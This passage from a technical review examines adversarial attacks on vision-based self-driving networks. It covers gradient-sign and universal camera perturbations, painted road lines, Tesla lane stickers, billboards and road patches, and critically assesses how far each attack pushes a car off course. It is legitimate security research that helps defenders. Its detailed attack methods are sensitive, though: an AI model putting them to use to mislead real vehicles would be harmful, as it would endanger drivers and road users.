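If the loop corrects some errors and amplifies others, the average steering error in an open-loop test may be a poor measure of how a network drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early systematic check of this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks with different data, architectures and training methods, and saved versions of each at up to 11 stages of training. They measured how far each version's steering differed from an expert's on recorded images. Then the networks steered through a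 town in the CARLA simulator that was not in the training data, making 25 trips per test, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake.

Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the mean squared steering error and the share of successful trips was 0.39 in absolute value. (A value of 1 would mean that the error predicts success perfectly.) In the new town, two networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. Two other networks also had similar errors, but one drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error during a turn hardly affects an average over a long recording.

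The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues also tested the networks on images from two cameras facing 30° to the left and right. These images show the road roughly as it looks from a car that has turned off course, so they test whether a network can recover. The higher correlation fits the theory of compounding errors well. However, weighting each error by speed, or adding up the errors over several frames, did not improve the prediction, even though both come closer to measuring the car's drift, perhaps because such a sum ignores the corrections that would have followed in a real drive.

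Haq, Shin and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results for each scenario, first with two networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and then with three in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They accepted an open-loop result if the average steering error was below 2.5°, and a closed-loop result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two outcomes differed in 44% and 34% of the 50 scenarios for the two networks in the first study, and in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the 90 scenarios for the three networks in the second. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

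Almost all the disagreements were runs in which the open-loop error was small but the car still strayed too far. Across the three networks, this happened in 150 of the 194 runs with an average error below 2.5°. An average error of 2.5° or more reliably predicted that the car would stray too far, as it did in 74 of 76 such runs.

The disagreement looks worse than it is, for two reasons. First, the networks were trained on real images and drove poorly in the simulator, where they failed in 83% of all runs. Second, the threshold of 2.5° was too high. Haq and colleagues describe it as the steering error that takes a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, but that is true of a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to the lane. A car that holds its front wheels 2.5° off keeps turning, and with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres it would be about four metres off centre in the same time.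 An error of 0.6° is enough to take it one metre off. Haq and colleagues report that halving their threshold would not change their conclusion, but half of 2.5° is still about twice 0.6°.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the smaller study and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that an average over a whole scenario includes long stretches of normal driving, which dilute the errors just before a failure. The correct steering angles were also doubtful, since they came from an autopilot that had followed a different path and seen different images. Stocco and colleagues therefore measured the error only in the three seconds before the car left the road. For each frame, they took the correct angle from the most similar-looking image in the human driving data.

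The researchers used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, along with a simulated copy, and made the networks fail by adding disturbances such as fog, blur or noise to the images. In these tests, open-loop errors and closed-loop failures mostly agreed, which shows that networks make large errors shortly before a failure. However, the method requires the time of the failure and images from the failed drive, so it can explain a failure afterwards but can't predict one from an ordinary recording.

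In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar found an even weaker connection for some of the older measures. They tested 82 variants of a current type of driving network in CARLA, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, and compared open-loop error with the Driving Score, which multiplies the completed share of the route by a penalty for infractions. The table shows the correlations beside those from 2018. The quantised error is the share of frames in which the network confuses left, straight and right. The relative error is the share in which it is wrong by more than 10% of the correct value.

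| Open-loop measure | Correlation with successful trips (Codevilla and colleagues) | Correlation with Driving Score (Aich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 | |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 | |
| Quantised error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty | | 0.69 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the Driving Score also falls when a car runs a red light or hits another vehicle, which a steering measure can hardly predict. Aich and colleagues proposed the measure in the last row. They run each image through the network several times, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and give more weight to errors on images where the predictions vary widely, because they expect the network to fail on the road in situations where its predictions are uncertain. The correlation rose to 0.80 when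 several separately trained networks replaced the random switching. However, on a small real vehicle driving longer routes, a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the Driving Score better than the weighted version.

### Errors that all point the same way

These studies examined networks' ordinary errors, but an attacker's errors have a different pattern. A steering error of 1° that lasts for one second at 20 metres per second turns a car by 7.4°. If the error switches randomly between 1° left and 1° right in each of 20 frames, its average size is the same, but the car typically turns by less than 2°. Wu and colleagues compare their attack with random noise by average deviation, so they may understate how much more dangerous the attack is if it pushes steadily to one side.

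Codevilla and colleagues draw the same distinction, but their claim that a consistent bias over a prolonged period "inevitably leads to a crash" is too strong, because in the feedback model a small bias may only move the car to a new position within its lane.

One of the attack methods developed by Boloor and colleagues searches for the painted lines that produce the largest sum of steering angles, to the left or to the right, over all the frames in which the lines are visible. At constant speed this sum is roughly proportional to how far the car turns, so the search tends to select lines that cause steering errors that add up. In their simulations, cars driving straight were comparatively hard to attack, and cars turning right were the easiest.

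## Changing the camera image: one perturbation per frame, or one for all frames

An attacker who alters the camera feed can use either an image-specific attack or a universal perturbation. An image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for each frame, which takes time while the car is moving. A universal perturbation is computed only once, but the same pattern has to work on straight roads and in bends. Both attacks build on the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced for image classifiers.

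### The gradient-sign method

The method starts from the gradient of the network's output, a list that gives, for every pixel value, how fast the output rises when that value rises. Training software computes such gradients routinely, so an attacker with white-box access can get one quickly. If F(x) is the steering output for an image x, the perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇F(x))

The sign is +1 for each pixel value that moves the steering to the right when increased, and −1 for each that moves it to the left. Adding η therefore pushes the output to the right, and subtracting η pushes it to the left. The size of the gradient at a pixel doesn't matter, because ε limits the change to each pixel separately and the attacker gains by changing every pixel by the full ε.

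Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient of a cost, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For steering, taking the gradient of the output itself avoids two problems with the obvious cost, the squared difference between the output and a reference angle. If the reference is the network's own output for the unaltered image, the squared difference and its gradient both start at zero. If the reference is the human driver's steering, the gradient pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error, so the attacker can't choose the direction.

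For a small perturbation, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the change in its output is roughly

g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient. The attack gives every η the same sign as its g, so all n terms are positive and the total is ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a gradient entry. This is the core of the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples in general. The bound on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the output grows with their number.

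With random signs, about half the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels, so its size typically grows only with the square root of n. DAVE-2 takes in an image of 200 by 66 pixels in three colour channels, or 39,600 values. If each value had equal influence and changed the output by one unit, the attack would add up to 39,600 units and the noise typically to about 200, making the attack about 200 times as strong. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the ratio was 239 at ε = 1. The close agreement is partly luck, since pixels differ in influence and a neural network isn't a simple sum, but it shows that the cancelling of random changes can account for a gap of this size.

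An experiment on handwritten digits also shows that random changes rarely line up with the harmful direction. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. They then trained a network of the same kind on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images.

### The first attacks on steering networks

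Chernikova and colleagues claimed in 2019 to be the first to demonstrate such attacks on steering networks. They used an optimisation search rather than the gradient-sign method. Their two best-known results come from different experiments. The L2 norm of 0.82 is for a network that classifies images as left, straight or right, and the 69-fold increase in squared error is for one that predicts an angle.

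That increase was the largest among 100 images. The median increase in squared error was a factor of 2.43, which makes the error itself about 56% larger. Even the worst case was modest in absolute terms. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, or about 3° by Chernikova and colleagues' conversion, so the image whose squared error grew 69-fold must have started with an error of at most about a third of a degree. They also report an average squared error of 0.03 for the same network without any attack, about twice the largest value under attack. The network evidently did unusually well on the 100 test images.

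In these experiments, the attack was far too slow to use on a moving car. Finding a perturbation for one image took about 5 seconds for one direction network and 25 seconds for the other.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared five attacks on three steering networks, including DAVE-2, in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, using Udacity's recordings of real roads. They counted an attack as successful if it shifted the normalised steering output by more than 0.3 (7.5° at 25° per unit), about three times the networks' ordinary error. With white-box access, four of the attacks succeeded on 91% to 100% of the images. The fifth, a gradient-sign attack repeated over five steps, succeeded on 16% to 59%.

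Surprisingly, the universal perturbations seemed slightly stronger than the image-specific ones. Optimised image-specific perturbations succeeded in 91.2% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the network, and optimised universal ones in at least 99.9%. This is probably because the image-specific attack was designed to find the smallest change that would shift the output by 0.3. In the one example that Deng and colleagues illustrate, it shifted the output by 0.31, while the universal perturbation shifted it by 0.72. They note that the universal perturbation also distorted the images more. A universal perturbation can therefore be very effective if the attacker is free to make it larger.

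The universal attack was clearly faster. On a desktop graphics card, the repeated gradient-sign attack added 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image and the optimised attack 0.10 to 0.24 seconds, while the universal perturbations added almost no time. At 20 frames per second, there are only 0.05 seconds for each image. A compromise is to train a second network in advance to generate a perturbation for each image. Generating one took about 0.005 seconds. When Deng and colleagues amplified this network's perturbations, the patterns resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the original image.

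They also trained perturbations on one network and used them against another, as a black-box attacker might. The success rate fell to about 4% on average. The highest rate was 30%, for a universal perturbation trained on a network called VGG16 and used against DAVE-2. This is good news for carmakers who keep their networks secret, but the threshold of 0.3 may make those networks look safer than they are. An attack that shifted the steering by 0.1, or 2.5°, would count as a failure, although a constant error of that size is enough to take a car out of its lane in the corner calculated earlier.

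*AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on complete driving systems, criticizes the same threshold more broadly because it does not account for whether a shift leads to a traffic violation. The tests were also open-loop.

### 800 attacks in a simulator

Wu and colleagues ran their attacks in a closed loop. The code they published with *Attacking End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses the first version of Udacity's simulator, from December 2016, so one unit of normalised steering output is again 25°. They averaged the size of the deviation over 800 attacks. At ε = 1, the image-specific attack moved the output by 0.478, a steering error of about 12°. The universal perturbation moved it by 0.111, or 2.8°, and random noise by 0.002, or 0.05°.

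The table shows how the universal perturbation and the noise changed with the bound ε.

| ε | Random noise | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 (0.005°) | 0.0373 (0.9°) |
| 1 | 0.0020 (0.05°) | 0.1109 (2.8°) |
| 2 | 0.0048 (0.12°) | 0.1294 (3.2°) |
| 4 | 0.0150 (0.4°) | 0.1131 (2.8°) |
| 8 | 0.0278 (0.7°) | 0.1275 (3.2°) |

The universal perturbation was almost 190 times as strong as the noise at ε = 0.1, but less than five times as strong at ε = 8.

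In the first row, ε probably counts brightness levels from 0 to 255. If so, an ordinary digital image can't hold a change of 0.1, because it stores whole numbers and rounding would remove the perturbation. An attacker would have to add the perturbation inside the driving software, after the image is converted to decimal values.

An image-specific error of 12° is large enough to take a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a lane margin of 0.9 metres over the line within five metres if nothing counteracts it. The network's usual corrections would not help much, because the attack recomputes the perturbation for every image. Wu and colleagues report that the car left its lane after a few seconds, and that both attacks run in real time on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The image-specific attack is therefore fast and strong enough to be dangerous almost anywhere on the road, and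 their claims about sharp corners and critical moments matter mainly for the universal perturbation.

### How to train a universal perturbation, and why it is weaker

Training a universal perturbation means looking for one pattern that shifts the output in the same direction for as many images as possible. Deng and colleagues start with a perturbation for a single image. For each of the other images in turn, they find the smallest additional change that makes the attack succeed and add it to the pattern.

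Wu and colleagues also update one shared pattern image by image. The step size, ξ, determines how strongly each update pushes the output towards the desired side for the current image. The learning rate, α, controls how much the shared pattern varies over the whole training. Large steps can turn the output for one image immediately, but the result may not carry over to other images. When α was above 0.01, the average deviation rose quickly, then began to fall after 100 steps. They chose α = 0.002 and ξ = 4, with 500 iterations.

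A universal perturbation should be weaker than an image-specific one of the same size, however well the training works. A pixel that shows a lane line in one frame may show bare asphalt in the next, and brightening it may then steer the car the other way. An image-specific attack can brighten the pixel in one frame and darken it in the next, but a universal perturbation changes it in the same direction every time, which helps the attack in some frames and hinders it in others.

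When perturbations are small, the best image-specific one shifts the output in each frame by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The universal perturbation with the largest average shift follows the sign of the gradient averaged over all frames, and its average shift is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of that averaged gradient. Positive and negative entries can cancel in the averaging, so this shift can't be larger than the average image-specific shift. The two are equal only if no pixel's influence changes sign between frames.

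At ε = 1, the universal perturbation of Wu and colleagues produced 23% of the shift that image-specific perturbations produced. In the simple model where the pixels' effects add up, this would happen if about 62% of the pixels' total influence in a typical frame worked for the attack and 38% worked against it.

The table also shows that increasing ε has a diminishing effect on the deviation. Raising ε tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, only triples the deviation, and above ε = 2 the deviation stops growing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's limited ability to generalise. They write that a stronger pattern may raise the output for some images and lower it for others, so the output varies more while the average deviation stays about the same.

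This can only be part of the explanation. The table averages absolute deviations, so a shift to the left counts as much as one to the right, and the averages would rise if a stronger pattern shifted the steering further in both directions. The limits of the steering range can't be the cause, because the deviation stops rising at 0.13 on a scale that extends to 1.

A more likely reason is that the network's response is not additive for larger perturbations. Its response to random noise supports this. Increasing ε from 1 to 8 made the noise about 14 times as effective, whereas a network that simply added up its inputs would have responded 8 times as strongly. A gradient describes the network's behaviour close to the original image, so a pattern built from gradients may work less well further away. The training may also contribute. If its updates are designed to turn the output to the desired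 side rather than push it as far as possible, a larger bound may not help once the pattern does this for most images.

Because the effect levels off early, strengthening a universal perturbation beyond that point makes it more visible without making it more effective. A very faint pattern also keeps more of its effect than one might expect. At ε = 0.1, the deviation is about 0.9°, which still exceeds the 0.6° that would use up a 0.9-metre lane margin by the end of the 15-metre corner if nothing corrected it.

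### UniAda: much larger errors, on known videos

A more recent attack, *UniAda*, produces far larger steering errors with a universal perturbation. Zhang, Keung and colleagues first published it in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2024, and a preprint followed in 2026. The attack changes steering and acceleration at the same time. In the tests, the goal was to make the car steer right and speed up.

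The attack processes a driving video in batches of five frames. For each batch, it computes how the network's steering and acceleration respond to the pixels, averages the result over the five frames, adjusts the shared pattern accordingly and clips any values beyond the bound ε. It goes through the whole video up to 250 times, which makes about 2,250 updates for a video of 43 frames. It gives more weight to frames on which the attack is still weak or pushes the wrong way. It also shifts weight between steering and acceleration when it makes faster progress on one than on the other.

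Zhang and colleagues tested UniAda on three driving networks. CILRS and CILR learned from ten hours of expert driving in the CARLA simulator and also use the car's speed and navigation instructions. MotionTransformer learned from Udacity's road recordings and uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, alongside the camera image. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 brightness levels in the seven simulated videos, and by at most 5 in the seven real ones.

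The table gives the average steering error in the intended direction for UniAda, four existing attacks, and UniEqual, a version of UniAda that gives steering and acceleration fixed, equal weights. All the attacks had the same bound on perturbation size and could alter the whole image.

| Attack | Perturbation | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | one per video | 29.2° | 25.6° | 3.54° |
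| UniEqual | one per video | 22.2° | 22.6° | 3.08° |
| DeepManeuver | one per video | 22.6° | 17.0° | 0.61° |
| DeepBillboard | one per video | 20.1° | 15.9° | 1.13° |
| Perturbation Attack | one per frame | 16.6° | 13.3° | 2.69° |
| Gradient-sign method | one per frame | 1.00° | 0.71° | 1.10° |

The degrees in this table need converting before they can be compared with the results of Wu and colleagues, because CARLA and the Udacity simulator have different steering ranges. CARLA's full range is 70° to either side, and Zhang and colleagues chose success thresholds such as 3.5° and 14°, which are 5% and 20% of that range. An error of 29.2° therefore seems to correspond to a normalised output of 0.42, which would be about 10° in the Udacity simulator. That is still more than three times the deviation that Wu and colleagues achieved with a universal perturbation and the same ε of 2.

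For MotionTransformer, the angle may be that of the steering wheel rather than the front wheels. Zhang and colleagues treat the network's output as radians, so the extreme value in Udacity's road recordings, -2.05, would be an angle of 117°, which is possible for a steering wheel but not for front wheels. If the output is a steering wheel angle, 3.54° is only about a quarter of a degree at the front wheels, assuming a steering ratio of 15. The threshold of 0.3 that Deng and colleagues used with the same recordings would also shrink, from 7.5° to about 1.1°, which would make their low success rates for perturbations carried over from another network more reassuring.

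In the table, universal perturbations mostly outperform image-specific ones. The argument from averaged gradients implies the opposite, but it applies to the best possible perturbations of each kind, and the gradient-sign method used for the image-specific ones takes just one step. That method also used a combined target for steering and acceleration, and on CILRS it raised the speed by 10.8 km/h while barely affecting the steering. An attacker who computes a universal perturbation in advance has time for thousands of steps, which seems to have outweighed the disadvantage of using one pattern for all frames.

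A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues trained each perturbation on the same video they tested it on. The videos have 15 to 66 frames, so each pattern is universal only within a few dozen known images. An attacker would need to know in advance almost exactly what the camera will record. It is not yet known how well a UniAda pattern works on a road or in traffic that it was not trained on. The tests were also open-loop, whereas the attack of Wu and colleagues, which caused smaller errors, acted on a car while it was driving through the simulator.

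The MotionTransformer results also show that an average can hide which way an attack pushed the steering. DeepManeuver pushed it left instead of right in four of the seven real videos, and DeepBillboard did so in three. UniAda pushed it right, as intended, in all seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MotionTransformer was harder to mislead because they altered only the camera image, not the optical flow.

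### A steady push and the turn to the other side

A universal perturbation trained to push the steering left lowers the steering output in almost every frame. On a straight road it acts like the constant bias described earlier. In a right-hand bend the output has to be clearly positive, and the perturbation reduces it, so the car turns too little and runs wide. Wu and colleagues write that their left attack makes it difficult to turn right, and vice versa.

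For the right-angled corner with a 15-metre radius, the network needs an output of 0.41, or 10.2°. The average push of 0.111 reduces the angle to 7.4°. If nothing corrects this, a car with a lane margin of 0.9 metres crosses the outer line about 10 metres into the 23.6-metre corner. The push also delays the turn, because the output has to exceed it before the wheels begin to point right.

In a left-hand bend, the same push makes the car turn too tightly and cut across the inner line. Based on geometry alone, the car reaches that line about as soon as it reaches the outer line in a right-hand bend. The side that Wu and colleagues single out is more dangerous only if running wide is worse than cutting in, or if the network is worse at correcting it. An attacker using a fixed push also can't choose between the two outcomes at each bend, because the outcome depends on which way the road turns.

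The evidence that this happens in practice is thin, because the paper offers only the demonstration video. Wu and colleagues don't report the number of crashes or lane departures, the radius of the corners or the car's speed through them, or separate deviations for bends and straights. They also don't report how often the car took the same corners safely without an attack or with random noise. *AD²* adds that Wu and colleagues tested a fairly simple network that relied only on a camera.

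Three of the seven real videos that Zhang and colleagues used show a turn. On MotionTransformer, UniAda's average error was 4.0° in these three and 3.2° in the other four. But the largest error, 8.15°, occurred on a straight road where the car was stopping behind another vehicle, and one of the turns had an error of only 1.97°. These are too few videos to show that a network is easier to push off course in a bend. The results also don't show whether a car would have made it round the bend, because the network wasn't steering one.

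Later work in the Udacity simulator did count collisions, though with obstacles rather than in corners. In *Adversarial Object-Aware Steering Attacks for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Jeon, Yook and colleagues (2025) placed a person, a car, a bus or a traffic light on the simulated road and trained DAVE-2 to avoid them. Their attack locates the object in each frame and converts its horizontal position into a target steering value, from -1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge. A second network, trained beforehand, then generates a perturbation intended to make DAVE-2 output that value.

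In 40 trials at up to 15 km/h, the car hit the object 90% of the time, compared with 17.5% with random noise and 10% with no perturbation. The output differed from its target by about 0.01 on average, which is a quarter of a degree. Jeon and colleagues show that an image-specific attack can control the steering precisely enough to aim a car at a stationary object. They state no bound on the perturbation, and their attack keeps correcting the car's course until the collision, so the result is little evidence of what a small, fixed error would do in a bend.

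## Patterns on the road and beside it

An attacker has to get into the car's computers to alter camera frames electronically. A pattern painted on the road or printed on a sign doesn't require that access, because the camera films it directly. But the attacker has much less control over how the pattern appears in the image. It covers only part of the frame, grows and changes shape as the car approaches, and looks different at noon and at dusk. Like a universal perturbation, a single design has to work in every frame in which it appears. It also can't be as faint as the electronic perturbations described so far, because it covers fewer pixels and must still work after being printed and filmed.

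*PhysGAN*, a study of roadside signs by Kong, Guo and colleagues, measured some of this loss on recorded video. When the gradient-sign method could change the whole image, the mean squared steering error of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network was between 103 and 218 in seven scenes. When the method could change only a roadside sign, and had to design it from a single frame, the error fell to between 3 and 16. The study's own method also changes only the sign, but it takes the car's whole approach to the sign into account, and the error was between 67 and 150. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from designing for one frame rather than from the small area, although the study's method may also have changed the sign more strongly.

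### Where a pattern is determines when it acts

A pattern can affect the steering from the moment the camera can make it out until the car has passed it. If the camera can make it out from 30 metres away, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is exposed for 1.5 seconds, and a car at 6 metres per second for 5 seconds. Ignoring tyre slip, a constant, uncorrected steering error moves both cars equally far sideways over that distance, but the person supervising the faster car has much less time to notice. An error of about 0.3° at the front wheels is enough to use up a lane margin of 0.9 metres over those 30 metres.

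An attacker who chooses where to put a pattern therefore also chooses when it affects a car. This fits the claim by Wu and colleagues about sharp corners, because a corner doesn't move and every car has to steer there. It fits their claim about critical moments less well, because many such moments depend on traffic, such as a lorry in the next lane, and a fixed pattern coincides with them only by chance. The pattern also affects cars for which the steering error is harmless, and their drivers may report it.

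### Painted lines in a simulator

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) ran an early closed-loop test of such patterns in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*. They placed black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and let the two driving networks supplied with it drive over them. The network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, was easier to mislead than the one trained to imitate human drivers.

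The researchers tested the imitation network in a right-hand bend, using 375 combinations of position, orientation and spacing for a pair of parallel lines. They ran the simulator and recorded what happened, which required no knowledge of the network's parameters. Many pairs had little effect, but some sent the car into the opposite lane, off the road or into an obstacle. The effective pairs had a narrow range of orientations.

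In one frame of this bend, the network's normalised steering output was 0.58 to the right without the painted lines and 0.18 to the left with them. Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal activations back to the pixels that caused them. These pixels were mostly along the curve of the double yellow line without the attack, and on the painted lines with it. The pattern under attack resembled that of a normal left turn, in which the strongest activations came from the curb. Boloor and colleagues therefore suspect that the network mistook the painted lines for a curb and steered away from it. This case supports the idea that corners are vulnerable, but the error was not small. The output moved by 0.76, or 53° on the scale of 70° per unit used in other CARLA studies.

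In the extended version of their paper, Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next pattern. Their original measure of success, the sum of the steering angles, worked poorly. When the lines pushed the car well off its path on a straight road, it steered back, so the angles to the left and right largely cancelled in the sum. The imitation network had learned to recover this way because its training included random changes to the car's starting position. The search worked better when it maximised the absolute difference from the normal steering in each frame. The table gives the outcomes of 600 runs of this improved search in each situation.

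| Situation | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These percentages don't measure the chance that a line on the road causes a crash, because the search keeps trying variations of patterns that have already worked, so successful patterns dominate the later runs. Comparing situations is more informative. Boloor and colleagues call right turns by far the riskiest, which is true of collisions, but left turns were just as vulnerable to lane departures. With the original measure, only 9.5% of the runs in the right turn ended in a collision, so how safe a road appears also depends on how well the attacker searches.

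Boloor and colleagues also tried to "hijack" the car, meaning to send it down another road without any traffic violation. At junctions, CARLA gives the imitation network an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The researchers recorded the steering for the route they wanted, then searched for lines that made the network steer the same way despite the original instruction. At a three-way junction, 25.9% of attempts made a car go straight on when it should have turned right, and 23.7% when it should have turned left. Diverting a car from a right turn to a left turn worked in only 1.4% of attempts, and no attempt made a car turn left when it should have gone straight on.

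### Stickers and a Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes a test of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in a real car. The lab examined software version 18.6.1, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*.

Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the lab first concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition "has good robustness". The outlet presumes that Tesla trained it on many broken or partly hidden lines. A system that accepts incomplete markings may also accept false ones. Three small stickers on the road were enough to make Autopilot detect a false lane. CDRinfo's *Hackers Use Little Stickers To Trick Tesla Autopilot Into The Wrong Lane* reports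 that, on a test track, Autopilot followed the false lane into the oncoming lane on the left.

Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and that this was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. According to Business Insider, the company added that no driver had ever encountered the problems in the lab's report. Tesla did not dispute in this reply that the car changed lanes. Its argument relies on the driver noticing the error and reacting in time, which is hardest when the other lane is occupied.

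Sato and colleagues also object that the stickers lay on a stretch without lane lines, whereas lane centering is designed for roads that have them. To test false lines on marked roads, they drew straight white lines in recorded driving scenes and ran openpilot on them. Even the most effective line for each scene pushed the car out of its lane in only 2.5% of cases when the lines could occupy 12 metres of road, and in 54% when they could occupy 36 metres. The lab's stickers covered less than 5 metres. A few stickers may therefore be dangerous mainly where real markings are missing, although Autopilot might have reacted differently from openpilot.

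The lab proposed that the car should recognise when a lane leads against the traffic and ignore it. A limit on sudden changes in steering angle might not have helped, since a car can change lanes smoothly.

### Signs beside the road

In papers presented in 2020, Zhou, Li and colleagues (*DeepBillboard*) and Kong and colleagues moved the pattern from the road to the roadside. Advertisements are common there, and drivers expect them to look odd.

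Zhou and colleagues optimised a billboard against a series of video frames at once so that it would push the steering in one direction throughout the approach. They printed it at 6 by 4 feet (1.8 by 1.2 metres) and filmed it from a human-driven car passing at 20 mph on a straight campus road. The recording began about 30 metres away, which gives 3.4 seconds of exposure. They then ran a version of DAVE-2 on the video. The table compares the average error they expected from their training videos with the average error they measured.

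| Light | Intended direction | Expected error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.3° | 8.9° |
| Sunny | right | 20.1° | 15.5° |
| Cloudy | left | 9.7° | 4.9° |
| Cloudy | right | 20.4° | 11.4° |
| Dusk | left | 42.3° | 26.4° |
| Dusk | right | 26.5° | 8.5° |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all six printed billboards pushed the steering in the intended direction on average. The measured error was between a third and three quarters of the expected error, though the researchers describe it as only slightly smaller than expected in many cases.

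The angles probably refer to the steering wheel, because Zhou and colleagues describe one of their datasets that way and an expected average error of 42° is more than the front wheels of most cars can turn. With a steering ratio of 15, the measured averages correspond to errors of 0.3° to 1.8° at the front wheels, about the size of the errors Wu and colleagues had in mind. Over the 30 metres, a constant, uncorrected error of this size would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase between 1 and 5 metres sideways.

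To judge danger, Zhou and colleagues counted the frames in which the steering error exceeded 19.8°, and found 268 out of 900. They chose this threshold because an error that large supposedly takes a car one metre off track in a third of a second at 20 mph. Like Haq and colleagues, they treated the steering angle as the car's direction of travel. If the front wheels were 19.8° off, the car would move about 0.6 metres sideways in that time. If the steering wheel were 19.8° off, the car would move only about 4 centimetres. The count therefore doesn't measure how often the car would have left its lane.

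Kong and colleagues wanted a sign that people could hardly tell apart from the original advertisement. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also rewarded the first network for each degree its sign shifted the steering. For the physical test, they printed altered Apple and McDonald's advertisements and drove past them at 20 mph, filming from 21 metres away.

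With the McDonald's sign, the error stayed below 2.5° for the first nine of 20 frames. It averaged 12° over the last six and peaked at 19.17° in the final frame, a figure the paper's introduction wrongly gives as an average. The average over all frames was 4.8° for this sign and 7.2° for the Apple sign, while the unaltered signs never caused an error above 2.2°. Signs with random noise also had almost no effect, so the result depends on the design of the pattern and not just on the presence of an unfamiliar sign.

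A steering error early in the approach carries the car farther sideways by the time it reaches the sign than the same error in the last frame, because the car has more distance left to travel. With the errors measured for the McDonald's sign, a car would drift less than half as far by the time it reached the sign as it would with a constant error of the same average size, but it would pass the sign with the same heading error. As after any brief error, the network could usually correct this if the road beyond left it enough room.

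Kong and colleagues also tried to find out where the errors would take a real car. A human driver going 5 mph steered once per second according to the calculated errors and reached the curb after 10 seconds. With the original sign, the car strayed up to 0.47 metres from its path, which indicates how imprecise the method was. With a sign produced by an older attack, it strayed 1.09 metres but did not reach the curb. The test is a useful illustration, but a driver who copies errors once a second is a poor stand-in for a network that receives a new image many times a second and can steer back.

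Objects beside the road also affect the steering only if the network uses that part of the image. In tests on recorded video, Zhou and colleagues found that the network hardest to mislead had been trained on images cropped to the road surface. They suggest that both the cropping and the random switching-off of neurons during training made it less sensitive to the billboard.

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to use a patterned object beside the track to lead a reinforcement-learning agent to a chosen place off the road within 25 time steps. They tested the attack in CarRacing, a simple driving game that shows the track from above. They trained a second network to predict how each action would change the agent's view, and used these predictions to optimise the object's pattern. On a straight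 and in bends to either side, the car left its normal path and ended up near the chosen place, though not always pointing the right way.

In this experiment, the attack depended on keeping the object in view. When Buddareddygari and colleagues allowed 30 steps instead of 25, the car ended up slightly further from the target because the object had moved out of view before the end. Shifting the object partly out of the picture also weakened the attack. The pattern needed strong contrast as well. When they limited its contrast to a tenth of the brightness range, it changed the driver's actions no more than a random pattern did.

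Their results also hint that a smaller error can do more damage in a corner, as Wu and colleagues would expect. On the straight, the attack changed the driver's actions by a mean squared error of 0.126 and reduced its reward by 18%. In the right-hand bend, the change was half as large, at 0.062, but the reward fell by 32%. However, the actions include braking and acceleration as well as steering, and the left-hand bend had the same 32% loss with the largest change in actions. Even a random pattern reduced the reward by 11% in the right-hand bend, so that bend may simply have been difficult.

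### A dirty patch in the lane

Sato and colleagues counted an attack on lane centering as successful if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. Leaving the lane meant moving sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. This definition fits lane centering because the system's safety depends on an attentive human taking over.

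Sato and colleagues designed a road patch that looks like dirt or an old repair. They limited it to shades of grey darker than the lane markings and kept the real lane lines visible where the patch covered them, so a person can still see where the lane runs.

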